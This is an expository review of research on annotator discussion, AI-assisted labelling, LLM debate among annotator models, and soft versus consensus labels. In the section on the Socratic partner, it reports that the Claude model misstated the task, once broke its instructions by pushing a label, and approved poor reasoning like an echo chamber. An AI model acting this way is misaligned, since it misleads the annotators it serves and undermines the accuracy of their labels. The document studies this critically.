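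Chiang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between groups and individuals. A difference in reliance alone was unlikely to produce one, because the program was right on only 56.7% of the profiles. If groups follow such a program 10 points more often than individuals do, whether it is right or wrong, they gain 5.7 points of accuracy and lose 4.3. The net gain of 1.3 points is too small to detect with 92 groups and six cases each. With a more accurate program, the same increase in reliance would have raised the groups' average accuracy by more, but groups would still have accepted more of the program's errors than individuals did.

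A program this weak is also a poor tie-breaker. In the earlier example of two annotators who are each 80% accurate, settling their disagreements with a source that is right 57% of the time would raise accuracy only to about 82%. A third annotator as good as they are would raise it to 89.6%. Even that small gain from the program assumes that the two annotators formed their opinions before seeing its answer, which some of these group members had not done.

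The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that discussion protects people from a model's errors, but it is an imperfect guide to annotation. Predicting a crime is different from applying a guideline, the program gave the groups no reasons to examine, and no groups talked without seeing its prediction. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues later tried to make such groups more critical by adding a language model to the discussion to play devil's advocate, on the grounds that groups don't always use AI assistance appropriately. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, who studied peers making decisions with AI assistance in *When in Doubt!*, say that understanding of how groups work with AI is limited.

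No study found so far compares annotators' discussions with and without model reasoning against gold labels. In Carro and colleagues' study, participants read a debate between models and then discussed questions with known answers, and their accuracy barely changed during the discussion. This tests whether discussion helps people who have already read a model's arguments. To test whether the arguments improve discussion, researchers would have to give the same items to groups that had read them and groups that had not, and include enough items on which the model is wrong to report those separately.

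## Can a model stand in for the other annotators?

Researchers have tried using a model as an annotator's discussion partner to avoid the waiting that makes live discussion expensive. They have also had groups of models discuss items without people. They hope the models will correct errors as good human colleagues would.

### A partner that asks questions

To test their Socratic system, Khadar and colleagues had 133 crowdworkers each label one product review for sarcasm and one sentence for the "lived in" or "died in" relation. The workers then discussed each label with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. The researchers told the model to question the worker's evidence, point out inconsistencies and encourage the worker to confirm the label once the reasoning was sound. They also told it not to use outside knowledge, such as what it had learned about where a person lived. After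 replying at least twice, workers could keep their label, change it or choose "not sure".

One annotator labelled a review straightforward and unfavourable. The model asked whether any part of it could be read as sarcastic, and the annotator found a line that could and changed the label. Another annotator had labelled a review sarcastic because of its title, "Love at First Sip? Not". The model asked whether the title "Didn't Like This At All" would have changed that judgement, and the annotator said it would. Questions like these show where an annotator draws the line between two labels, which can't be seen from the label alone.

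The researchers compared their results with data Schaekermann and colleagues published from their 2018 group discussions of the same reviews and sentences. The sarcasm reviews have no gold labels, so the researchers could compare only how often people changed their labels. People changed 6.2% of labels after talking to the model and 11.4% in the 2018 discussions, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.066). On the relation task, they changed 23.9% after talking to the model and 7.6% in the 2018 discussions (p < 0.001).

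Accuracy on the relation task rose from 53.5% to 64.8% with the model, but only from 47.2% to 48.9% in the 2018 data. These figures cover 21 sentences with gold labels. The new study had 71 labels for these sentences, which gives its final accuracy a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, while the 2018 data had 1,003. The paper reports no significance test for accuracy. The new participants were also 6 points ahead before any discussion.

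### Weighing the comparison with 2018

The published counts also show how accurate people were on sentences where the right answer was yes and on those where it was no.

| Labels | Right answer yes | Right answer no | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking to the model | 69% | 44% | 54% |
| After talking to the model | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| 2018 benchmark, before | 91% | 32% | 47% |
| 2018 benchmark, after | 94% | 33% | 49% |

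The 2018 workers answered yes nearly three-quarters of the time, although the right answer was usually no. Their overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the proportion of sentences whose right answer is yes. If yes and no sentences counted equally, final accuracy would be 64.9% with the model and 63.5% in the benchmark, and the 16-point gap would almost disappear. Accuracy would still improve more with the model, by about 8 points compared with about 2 in the benchmark.

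The breakdown also eases the earlier concern that yes might have been the right answer to most of the 2018 sentences. But it raises the opposite concern about the new study. Answering no every time would have got 45 of the 71 labels right, one fewer than the 46 the participants got right after talking to the model.

The model did sometimes push annotators towards the label "not expressed". It told several of them that a sentence had to state the relation outright, which misrepresented the task. For example, one sentence reports that Litvinenko died of poisoning "in his home in London", and an annotator who accepted this rule might decide that it doesn't express that he lived there. In an extreme case, the model broke its instructions and told an annotator that "not expressed" was the more accurate label.

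A general shift towards answering no can't explain the whole improvement, though. The number of yes labels fell from 43 to 33. If people had changed ten of those 43 at random, they would have corrected about six errors and introduced about four, for a net gain of fewer than two correct labels. The actual gain was eight, so people mostly changed wrong labels.

It is less clear that the model's questions caused this. Khadar and colleagues did not randomly assign people to talk to the model, talk to a group or reconsider alone. Writing justifications may have been enough to help Drapeau and colleagues' workers. The Socratic system also makes people explain themselves, and one participant described the experience as "a slightly improved version of journaling". A blank text box might therefore have produced part of the gain.

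The 2018 figures also understate what group discussion can do, because they include some labels that workers didn't disagree on enough to discuss. Schaekermann and colleagues' own analysis found a significant benefit. A fair trial would randomly assign workers from one crowd to the model, human groups or written self-explanation.

Using a model in place of the other annotators mainly reduces waiting, rather than work. Participants spent an average of 15.4 minutes labelling and discussing two items, or nearly 8 minutes per item, while the 2018 workers spent about 6 minutes per text, excluding breaks. Khadar and colleagues paid $5 for two labels and a survey, whereas the 2018 workers earned $6 for ten labels. The newer rate was closer to a decent hourly wage, so the method doesn't account for all of the difference in cost.

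### More confident annotators

Participants were "very sure" of 57.5% of their labels before talking to the model and 85.3% afterwards. In the 2018 data, the figure barely changed, from 65.7% to 66.4%. The often-quoted 28% gain in confidence is the share of labels that participants moved from "somewhat sure" to "very sure" (28.2%), not the share of participants who became more confident.

Khadar and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the labels now matched people's own perspectives better. This is plausible for sarcasm, where people changed few labels but may have understood their reasons better. But on the relation task, about a third of the final labels with a known answer were still wrong. A team that used confidence to decide which labels to check could miss many of those errors.

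The model also encouraged confidence directly. Its most common type of message approved the annotator's label, and in one conversation it suggested relabelling the item "with your 'Sarcastic' label and high confidence". One participant reasoned that if the model understood the argument, other people would too. But the model sometimes approved poor reasoning, and a few participants complained that it was an echo chamber or that they could steamroll it.

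### Models that discuss items with each other

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the whole group with three models. Each model first labels the item alone and writes out its reasoning. If all three labels match, that label is final. Otherwise, each model reads everyone's labels and reasoning and labels the item again. If the models still disagree after two rounds of this, the majority label is used.

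The researchers tested the procedure on 200 items from each of five datasets that experts had already labelled. The tasks included finding the relation between two entities in a financial document, judging whether a statement pointed to tighter or looser monetary policy, and identifying the function of a passage in a court decision. The number of possible labels ranged from 3 to 32.

Accuracy and Fleiss' kappa rose over the rounds on all five datasets. By the end, agreement was nearly perfect, and fewer than ten items remained in dispute. The discussions also produced more accurate labels than a majority vote on the models' first answers. This comparison is better evidence for discussion than a rise in kappa alone, because the vote used the same models and the same initial reasoning.

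The improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the models weighed each other's arguments well. One group consisted of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasons at length before answering. On its own, Claude was 73% accurate on the financial relations, compared with 67% for GPT-4o and 62.5% for Gemini when they reasoned step by step. Tseng and colleagues found that Claude rarely changed its label, whether the label was right or wrong.

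If the other two models always adopted Claude's original labels, agreement would be perfect and the two weaker models would improve to 73%, but the group would be no more accurate than Claude was before the discussion. The real groups were not this simple, because GPT-4o and Gemini sometimes changed correct labels as well as wrong ones. But the example shows why a group needs to beat its best member, not just its average member or a majority vote, to show that discussion is worthwhile.

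*Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier pilot by the same team, made that comparison with three models that discussed items from six datasets. Discussion improved accuracy on most of the datasets, but the best single model, usually GPT-4o, still outperformed the groups. On one dataset of clinical notes, discussion made the labels less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to change its correct labels to match those of the other models.

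The pilot's best overall result came from asking GPT-4o for five separate lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer. This averaged 69.6% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for a single direct answer, but tripled the cost. A group of models could still be useful when a team has no gold labels for finding the best one. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what newer models could achieve.

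Claude's tendency to keep its first answer helps when that answer is right. On the court decisions, though, it was right only 46.5% of the time when it worked alone, so it kept many wrong answers. Tseng and colleagues suggest that Claude may be overconfident, or that its reasoning may persuade the other models even when it is wrong. They did not test either explanation separately.

### Simulating two experts

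He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested whether models could reproduce the discussion between two education experts. The experts had independently labelled 825 tutor utterances from mathematics lessons, using 29 categories, such as giving a hint or praising a student's process, and a "none" option. They disagreed on 336 utterances and discussed these until they reached a consensus.

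The researchers gave each of two copies of GPT-4o a different expert's original labels and had the copies debate every disputed utterance for up to ten rounds. The outcome matched the experts' consensus 52.1% of the time. It matched 47.6% of the time when each copy also received a description of its expert drawn from that expert's doctoral thesis.

The models started with the experts' own two answers, so a coin toss between those answers is a better baseline than a random choice among all 30 labels, which would be right 3.3% of the time. The coin toss would match the experts' final label 50% of the time if they always settled on one of their original answers. In the version without expert descriptions, the researchers counted 38 unresolved debates as wrong, and settling those by coin toss would raise the expected match rate to about 58%. The debates therefore did a little better than chance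 at choosing between the two experts' answers, and somewhat better than that if the experts sometimes agreed on a third label.

In the second test, the models did not see the experts' labels. GPT-4o labelled all 825 utterances twice, once in the role of each expert, and was 40.2% accurate in one role and 41.3% in the other. The two simulated experts disagreed on 110 utterances, about a third as many as the real experts. Their debates settled 100 of these disagreements, but only 24 of the 110 outcomes were correct, hence the reported accuracy of 21.8%.

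The debates ended with few correct labels, mostly because of errors made before they began. Afterwards, accuracy over all 825 utterances was 41.3%, or about 341 correct labels. Of these, 24 came from disputes, so about 317 came from utterances on which the two roles had agreed. Subtracting 317 from each role's total of correct labels before the debates leaves about 15 in the disputes for one role and 24 for the other. The roles couldn't both be right when their labels differed, so only about 39 of the 110 disputes began with a correct label from either role.

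If the debates never introduced a new label, they therefore reached the right answer in about 24 of 39 winnable cases, or 62%, close to the 58% estimated for the first test. The models were about equally good at choosing between a right and a wrong answer in both tests, but in the second test both options were usually wrong. Always using the better role's label, without any debate, would also have given 24 correct labels.

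Agreement between the simulated experts was a poor guide too, because only about 44% of the 715 labels they agreed on were correct. Telling one model to imitate different people had not made its judgements different enough. When He and colleagues compared several models, κ was between about 0.68 and 0.90 across roles played by the same model, and between about 0.48 and 0.64 across different models in the same role. In their main study, they used disagreements among models from six companies to find difficult utterances, and asked the real experts about those.

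### When discussion moves beyond averaging

Theories of how groups form opinions often treat discussion as averaging. In the DeGroot model, each person repeatedly moves part of the way towards the others' beliefs. Suppose annotator A thinks a label has a 60% chance of being right and annotator B thinks it has a 40% chance. If each moves a quarter of the way towards the other, they reach 55% and 45%, then 52.5% and 47.5%, and gradually approach 50%. Neither can go above 60% or below 40%.

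The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds stubbornness by mixing each new belief with the person's initial belief. This can prevent complete agreement, but every belief stays within the range of the initial beliefs because each new one is an average of numbers from that range.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that groups of models often left the range. To explain this, they proposed that each model also has a hidden belief, or anchor, that keeps pulling on its answer. This is separate from anchoring on a suggestion. For two annotators, A's next belief is

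A + α × (B − A) + β × (b − A)

Here α is how strongly A is pulled towards the other annotator, b is A's hidden anchor, and β is how strongly A is pulled towards that anchor. B's belief changes in the same way. The following table uses α = 0.25, and in the version with anchors, both annotators have b = 0.9 and β = 0.35.

| Round | Averaging only: A and B | With hidden anchors: A and B |
|---|---|---|
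| 0 | 0.600 and 0.400 | 0.600 and 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.550 and 0.450 | 0.655 and 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.733 and 0.729 |
| 5 | 0.503 and 0.497 | 0.854 and 0.854 |

With anchors, both annotators become more confident than either was at the start, and they agree sooner, though neither has seen new evidence about the item. If the anchors favour a wrong label, the annotators become just as confident in that label.

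Pokharel and Dantu tested this on medical diagnosis. Three copies of the same model received a list of symptoms, gave probabilities for possible diseases and revised them over five rounds. In each round, each copy saw its previous answer and one neighbour's. The researchers ran ten cases three times with each of three models, and checked whether the probability of the correct disease rose more than 10 percentage points above the highest starting value.

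| Model | Runs that rose more than 10 points above the range | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 57% |

In one run, three copies of Llama with nearly identical starting beliefs went from about 60% to 93% confidence in the correct diagnosis, COVID. Yet Llama was the least accurate model overall. Confidence in the right disease can rise substantially and still be lower than confidence in a wrong one. The difference in accuracy is only about four runs out of 30, so it doesn't show that moving outside the range of starting beliefs is harmful. Without accuracy figures from before the discussions, we also can't tell whether they helped.

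The differences between the models depend on the 10-point threshold. With a threshold of 2 points, all three left the range in about 75% of runs. Pokharel and Dantu also fitted their equation to two runs of each case and used it to predict how beliefs would change in the third. For Llama, the equation explained 44% of the variation on average, compared with about 5% for the averaging models. For Qwen it did no better than averaging, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. The hidden anchor therefore describes one model's behaviour on one task reasonably well. They acknowledge that they inferred the anchor from the answers and did not find it inside the model.

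Moving outside the starting range can also be rational. If two annotators start with no preference between two labels, and each finds independent evidence that makes the same label 60% likely, the combined evidence makes it about 69% likely, so both should become more confident. That increase is unjustified if they found the same evidence. Three copies of one model reading the same symptoms are closer to this second case.

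### Why some model discussions succeed

A general form of the earlier 100-item calculation makes these results easier to compare:

accuracy after discussion = c + t × s

Here c is the share of items that everyone labels correctly at the start, t is the share on which the group disagrees but at least one member is right, and s is the share of those disputes that end on the right label. The formula assumes that nobody thinks of a new label during the discussion. In the 100-item example, t was 32%, so discussing well could raise accuracy a lot.

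For the simulated education experts, c was about 38% and t only about 5%, so even perfect debates would have raised accuracy to 43%, less than two points above the better role. Higher accuracy would have required more accurate members, or members that made different mistakes, rather than better debate prompts.

The groups in Tseng and colleagues' main study had better prospects because they combined different models, whose errors were less likely to coincide, and because most of the tasks were easier for the individual models. Their discussions beat a majority vote but fell short of the estimated maximum value of c + t, because some models kept wrong labels and others changed correct ones. The datasets had also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on some of the answers, which is unlikely for the new tutoring labels.

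A team with a small set of gold labels can estimate c and t before it pays for any discussion. If t is small, it should look for different models or use human annotators. If t is large, it can test whether discussion settles the disputes better than a vote or the best single model.

In the Socratic system, the model is not supposed to offer a label, so any correction has to come from the annotator, who may notice an overlooked phrase when asked to defend an answer. The team therefore still has only one person's judgement of the item. If the model replaces a second annotator, the team loses the disagreements that would have shown which labels to check.

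## Does a shared understanding carry over to new items?

Most teams can't discuss every item, so they discuss a sample and hope that what they learn improves the labels on the rest. Projects that label reasoning traces rely on this carry-over more than most, because their categories are new and no established manual defines them. Two careful readers may disagree about when a model is "overthinking". Annotators usually address this by labelling a small pilot set, discussing their labels, rewriting the guidelines and repeating the process.

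Annotators who discuss items and then relabel them in a second round can agree by remembering what they decided. To find out whether they now read traces the same way, the team has to measure their independent agreement on items that nobody has discussed.

Even that test can't show that the shared reading is correct. Suppose 16 in every 100 traces depend on a question the guidelines don't answer, and two annotators each guess, so they disagree on about 8 of the 16. They then agree on a rule and apply it to every such trace. If chance agreement is 0.5, κ rises by 0.16 on new traces whether the rule is right or wrong, but each annotator's accuracy rises by 8 points if it is right and falls by 8 points if it is wrong. A wrong rule also does more damage than a wrong decision about one item, because it mislabels every similar item in the dataset.

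### Twelve pilot traces

Ramineni and colleagues followed this cycle for *BiasTrace*, their labels for reasoning about social stereotypes. Two of the researchers labelled 12 traces, refined the instructions, definitions and examples, and then measured their agreement again on the same 12. The table shows their agreement alongside the later agreement between people and DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that labelled the full dataset.

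| Behaviour | Pilot κ before refinement | Pilot κ after refinement | κ between model and people on later traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group assumption | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Outside knowledge about social groups | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Overthinking | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Bias acknowledgement | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Outside knowledge about the topic | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Meta reflection | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
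| Unresolved (dropped) | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Missing logic (dropped) | – | – | 0.18 |

Bias acknowledgement means that the model's reasoning contains a warning against stereotyping. Meta reflection means that the reasoning contains remarks about the question itself, such as a guess that it comes from an exam.

The rises in κ look dramatic partly because the pilot had only 12 traces. If one annotator finds meta reflection in a single trace and the other finds none, they agree on 11 traces, but κ is 0 because that is the agreement expected by chance when one annotator always answers no. If the second annotator then accepts the one case, κ becomes 1, so the largest rise in the table could come from a single changed label. A κ of 0.25 on 12 yes/no items requires at least three disagreements, so the rise for bias acknowledgement involves slightly more change, but perhaps still on only three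 traces.

Ramineni and colleagues state that they computed the final figures on the same traces they had used for refinement. The same two people then independently labelled 100 more traces, which is the right test. The paper describes their agreement on these as strong but gives no κ, so readers can't compare it with the near-perfect scores from the pilot. Even agreement on 12 out of 12 traces the annotators had never discussed would have been weak evidence, because two people who disagree on 22% of traces still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on 12 in a row.

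The last column offers indirect evidence. The model received the definitions in writing, and prompts with the most detailed examples worked best. Six behaviours reached a κ of 1.00 in the pilot, but the model's agreement with people on those six ranged from 0.07 to 0.84. The pilot scores from before refinement predicted the model's agreement somewhat better, since the two behaviours people already agreed on were also the two on which the model did best. Meta reflection, which started at a κ of 0, is the main exception. Its definition may have improved a lot, or its initial score may have rested on one trace.

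A low κ in that column could mean that the model misapplies a definition that works for people, but only if the two annotators agreed well on "unresolved" in the later traces. If they did not, their perfect pilot score did not reflect a shared understanding, and the model had no consistent labels to match. The annotators' κ on those traces would distinguish these cases, but it is missing. Neither annotator found an example of "missing logic" in the pilot, so they had no agreed case from which to refine that definition.

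The model's own figures also come partly from familiar items, since they cover the whole human-labelled set, including 21 traces the researchers had used to choose the model and its prompt.

The remaining data differed from the labelled sample too. People labelled only traces from two Qwen models, and the researchers chose traces so that about 80% ended in a wrong answer. Across the full set, the Qwen models were wrong less than 10% of the time. Half of the traces in the full set came from another model, GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning averaged 24 or 86 tokens (words or parts of words) depending on its settings, compared with about 450 for the Qwen models. Nobody compared the labelling model's labels with people's on those shorter traces.

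Ramineni and colleagues found that overthinking was the strongest predictor of stereotyped answers, while outside knowledge about the topic had no significant effect overall (p = 0.506). But the model's labels for outside knowledge agreed with people's at a κ of only 0.30. Random labelling errors tend to hide real relationships, so using outside knowledge may matter more than the analysis suggests.

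### An audit on other dialogues

*DeliChess* includes the follow-up measurement that the *BiasTrace* paper leaves out, although its annotators labelled human conversation rather than model reasoning. The twelve trainees described earlier recorded each chat message's function (such as proposing a move or asking for reasons), whether the speaker hedged, and whether the same kind of message would be useful from an AI that supports a group's discussion.

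The trainees had seen the reference labels before their final attempt. In a separate audit, the researchers collected independent second labels for 12 of the 107 finished dialogues (roughly 860 messages) and compared them with the dataset's existing labels. They also had Gemini 3.5 Flash label every message using the written guidelines.

| What annotators judged | Trainees' κ before seeing the reference | Trainees' κ after seeing it | κ in the later audit | Gemini's κ with people |
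|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function of the message | 0.554 | 0.916 | 0.715 | 0.514 |
| Hedging | 0.570 | 0.894 | 0.923 | 0.522 |
| Usefulness for an AI | 0.357 | 0.842 | 0.610 | 0.409 |

Nobody could copy an answer in the audit. κ for function and usefulness was lower than when the reference was visible, but still well above the trainees' first attempt. About 44% of the rise in κ remained for function, 52% for usefulness, and all of it for hedging. This is good evidence that training on a small set of messages can carry over to new ones.

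The comparison is rough, because the trainees' scores measure agreement with a reference and the audit measures agreement between annotators. The audit is probably the stricter test, since two people who each depart from a reference in their own way will usually agree with each other less than either agrees with the reference. Selection doesn't explain the improvement either, because the researchers hired the best 12 of 14 candidates and the first-attempt figures cover only those 12. Practice during the project may explain some of it. The paper does not report how the researchers chose the audit dialogues or who relabelled them.

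Hedging probably carried over best because annotators could look for visible signs. A statement about the task counted as hedged if it contained an expression such as "maybe" or "I think", or took the form of a question. To judge usefulness, annotators had to imagine an AI making the same move and decide whether it would help the group, and two well-trained people can still disagree about that. Overthinking in *BiasTrace* has a similar visible test, a limit of three returns to the same answer options, which Ramineni and colleagues chose to make annotation more consistent.

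Gemini scored about as well as the trainees did before they saw the reference, when both had only the written guidelines. The trained annotators did much better, even on hedging. The reviewed examples may have taught them things that the guidelines didn't make clear, such as which questions count as hedged, or Gemini may just be worse at the task. If the examples made the difference, a team that gives a model or a new annotator only its guidelines won't pass on everything the original annotators learned.

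### Four rounds of changing guidelines

Another way to avoid relying on memory is to use new items in every round, as Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) did with tweets in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. For example, someone might refuse a COVID vaccine because she wants to have babies one day, without stating the premise that vaccines cause infertility. The task resembles labelling a reasoning trace because annotators must work out how one statement is meant to support another.

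Three master's students labelled four sets of 36 to 40 tweets, working alone on each set and then meeting to discuss it. Krippendorff's alpha for whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was 0.018 in the first set and 0.454 in the third. The students had not discussed the tweets in the third set before labelling them, so they couldn't have raised agreement by remembering earlier decisions about those tweets.

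But the task also changed between sets. Starting with the second set, the students had to write out the premises and conclusion of each argument, which made them commit to an interpretation. Before the third, the team defined more precisely which unstated claims about COVID-19 or immigration counted. Agreement rose more sharply after this change than after the first.

A narrower definition can raise agreement by removing difficult cases. For example, two students might disagree about whether a tweet hinting that politicians always lie is controversial enough to count. If the new guidelines exclude general remarks about politics, both will answer "none" without having resolved their disagreement. Narrowing the definition is a sensible way to improve guidelines, but it means the rise in alpha reflects both a better shared understanding and an easier question. The team could have separated the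 two effects by having the students apply both the old and the new definitions to the same new tweets.

In the fourth set, alpha fell to 0.310. Pastor and Oostdijk blame Annotator 1, whose work deteriorated over runs of consecutive tweets, especially towards the end of a set. They excluded the annotator from the main project. However, their figures don't fit that explanation well, because on the labels alone Annotator 2 was the outlier. Annotators 1 and 3 agreed strongly in the fourth set (κ = 0.746). Alpha for three people is usually close to the average of the three pairwise kappas, so Annotator 2's agreement with both of the others must have been not much above chance.

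Annotator 1's reconstructions of the arguments may still have been poor, since agreement on the labels does not measure their quality. The fall in alpha may also be due to chance, because with only 40 tweets in a set, alpha can easily move by 0.1 or more. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise from the first set to the third, which was three times as large as the later fall.

### The same guidelines with different teams

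The main project tested the finished guidelines on a larger scale. Five annotators labelled a reference set of 186 tweets, then discussed it to consolidate their understanding. The researchers added examples of common types of argument to the guidelines and made no further changes. Different groups of three then independently labelled the other 1,296 tweets in seven batches.

| Annotators | Alpha for whether the tweet contains an enthymeme, by batch |
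|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.712, 0.759 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.335, 0.395, 0.571 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.324, 0.388 |

Across all these batches, alpha was 0.516, compared with 0.459 among the five annotators on the reference set. Annotators trained on the guidelines could therefore reach moderate agreement on new tweets, slightly above the best result of the students who had helped write the guidelines. The small increase over the reference set doesn't show that the discussion helped, because different combinations of people worked on the two parts.

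The five annotators shared a discussion, a training session and a set of guidelines, but they still read some items differently. Those who agreed most after the discussion had also agreed most before it. On the reference set, pairwise κ among Annotators 1, 2 and 3 reached 0.803 when they chose between an unstated premise, an unstated conclusion and no enthymeme, and they continued to agree well on their own batches. Annotators 4 and 5 had agreed less with the rest of the group, and the batches that included them had lower alphas.

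Pastor and Oostdijk conclude that most of the variation in agreement comes from who was on the team. That can't explain all of it, because Annotators 2, 3 and 4 worked together on three batches and their alpha ranged from 0.335 to 0.571. The batches may have differed in difficulty or in how many enthymemes they contained, and tiredness may have contributed. Annotators completed about 7.5 tweets an hour and consistently said that their work got worse after two hours in a day. A team that measures agreement only once, in a short pilot with fresh annotators, will miss this decline.

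After the original annotators, two more people reviewed each tweet and could either choose an existing interpretation or write their own. The reviewers agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other, as expected, because the reviewers had seen the annotators' answers. Pastor and Oostdijk therefore left these reviews out of their agreement figures and don't treat the extra agreement as evidence that the majority was right.

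### Why rationales are harder to label than answers

Annotators can agree on a label but read the reasoning differently. In one tweet, the writer expressed outrage that someone had used false data to recommend COVID vaccines for children, and claimed that the real aim was socialist control. Two of Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators marked it as an enthymeme, and a third found no enthymeme. One of the two thought the unstated premise was that using false data is outrageous. The other supplied a premise about authorities using manipulated data to serve a political agenda. Their labels count as agreement in alpha, although they had found different arguments.

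A model's final answer is usually easier to code than its reasoning. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) had eight models respond to stereotypes with a fixed choice in one field and a written rationale in another. Software could read the choice directly. Three model judges each labelled the rationale as endorsing the stereotype, endorsing it with qualifications, analysing it neutrally, denying it or refusing to answer. The researchers then reduced these five labels to biased or not biased and took the majority.

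To check the coding, two people separately labelled 80 responses that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. The researchers locked both sets of labels before the annotators reviewed their disagreements together. The automatic coding matched the final human label for 95.0% of the choices but only 75.9% of the rationales. Where all three judges agreed, the match on rationales rose to 91.3%. These figures compare models with people on deliberately hard cases, so they don't measure how often two people would agree on ordinary ones. They do suggest that labels for a model's choice can be much more reliable than labels for its justification, even when both come from the same response.

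Annotators can't reliably infer a rationale's stance from the choice beside it. The labels for choice and rationale differed in 34.2% of the 7,959 responses where both were valid. In nearly all of these, the model chose the stereotyped answer but wrote a rationale that the judges did not consider an endorsement of the stereotype. The tasks forced the model to pick an option, so picking the stereotyped one did not necessarily mean agreeing with it.

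Gan and colleagues rewrote their 200 stereotype statements in four question formats, making 800 versions, and two people reviewed 200 of these. After adjudication, 17 of the 200 reviewed versions had critical faults. The researchers excluded those 17 and checked that their main results held, but they did not assume that the same failure rate applied to the 600 versions nobody had reviewed.

Some items are difficult to label because the guidelines don't specify a standard for good reasoning. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) collected inferences on which formal logic and everyday judgement conflict. For example, in classical logic, "2 + 2 is not 5" implies "If 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside", because an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. Most people would reject this inference because the car has nothing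 to do with the sum.

One of the study's models, a version of Qwen3 trained to reason at length, rewrote the "if" statement in such a case in an equivalent logical form and concluded that the inference was sound. An annotator marking gaps in that trace's logic would find none by the formal standard, but by the everyday standard the conclusion doesn't follow from anything relevant. Two annotators could discuss the trace for a long time without noticing that they were applying different standards. Once they notice, they can specify in the guidelines which standard to use and have a reasonable chance of agreeing on the next case.

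A model that labels traces may not adapt so easily. Ozeki and colleagues told models explicitly to judge inferences by plausibility, relevance and common sense. They measured each model's preference on the conflicting cases as

share of answers that match formal logic − share that match everyday judgement

All the models moved towards everyday judgement, but none scored much below −0.65. For a model that always answers yes or no, a score of −0.65 means it followed the everyday standard in about 82% of the conflicting cases. The two gpt-oss models stayed close to zero, so they followed each standard about equally often.

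These models were judging short inferences, not labelling traces, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But the same problem could arise in projects like *BiasTrace*, where people refine the guidelines through discussion and a model applies them to the rest of the data. The people may come to share a standard that the model follows only some of the time, even when it is given the same instructions in writing. Independently labelling a small set of new traces from every model in the dataset would show where this happens.

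## What is lost when disagreement is resolved

Discussion can teach annotators to apply one standard, but this improves a dataset only if each item has one right label, which perspectivists deny.

### Checkable answers and answers that depend on the reader

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One passage said that little effort went into converting local people to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. All four annotators marked this as contradicting the claim that the Jesuit presence helped to convert local people. One of the four also marked the claim as implied, with an explanation about a speaker who "does not understand", which has nothing to do with the passage. Deleting that second label loses nothing of value, since all four annotators, including the one who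 wrote it, rejected it when they reviewed the labels at least a month later.

*Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification* (2025) uses the sentence "Refugees should not receive government assistance" to illustrate the subtle cases on which annotators differ, whereas they tend to agree on explicit threats and slurs. One reader may see an opinion about public spending and another may see hostility to refugees, without either misreading the sentence. A guideline could settle the label by stating that demands to withhold aid from a group count as hate speech, but the label would then record the guideline writer's decision rather than how people read the sentence. Researchers call differences like this human label variation, where people give different labels for valid reasons.

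### A message that 60 of 100 readers find offensive

Suppose 60 of 100 readers find a message offensive and 40 do not. A team can store the consensus label, "offensive", which counts as a probability of 1.0 in training. Or it can store the distribution, 0.6, often called a soft label. Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its cross-entropy, a penalty for predictions that don't fit the target. If the target is p and the model predicts q, the penalty is

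−[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

| Model's predicted probability of "offensive" | Penalty if the target is 1.0 | Penalty if the target is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the consensus label, the penalty keeps falling as the model approaches certainty, but with the distribution it is lowest at a probability of 0.6 and large near certainty, because of the 40 readers who disagree.

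A team can teach a model that 60% of readers find a kind of message offensive without having 100 people read each message. If it trains the model on individual labels for many similar messages, the model learns to predict 0.6, because the average penalty over 60 yes labels and 40 no labels equals the penalty for a target of 0.6. Majority voting exaggerates the agreement. A majority of five randomly chosen readers will call such a message offensive 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so about 98% of the time, so adding voters moves the labels further from the actual 60/40 split.

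A moderator can use the distribution to decide whether to hide the message. If offending one reader is w times as bad as hiding the message from one reader who wouldn't mind it, the moderator should hide it when p, the share of readers it would offend, is above 1/(1 + w). On a children's site with w = 4, the threshold is 0.2 and the moderator should hide the message, while on a debating forum with w = 0.5, the threshold is 0.67 and the moderator should leave it up. The consensus label would lead both sites to hide it. Teams also need the distribution to predict how an audience will react or to pick out contentious messages for human review.

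An item whose answer can be checked needs a single label. If 40 of 100 annotators misread the passage about the Jesuits, "contradiction" is still the correct label, and the 0.6 measures only the proportion of annotators who read the passage correctly.

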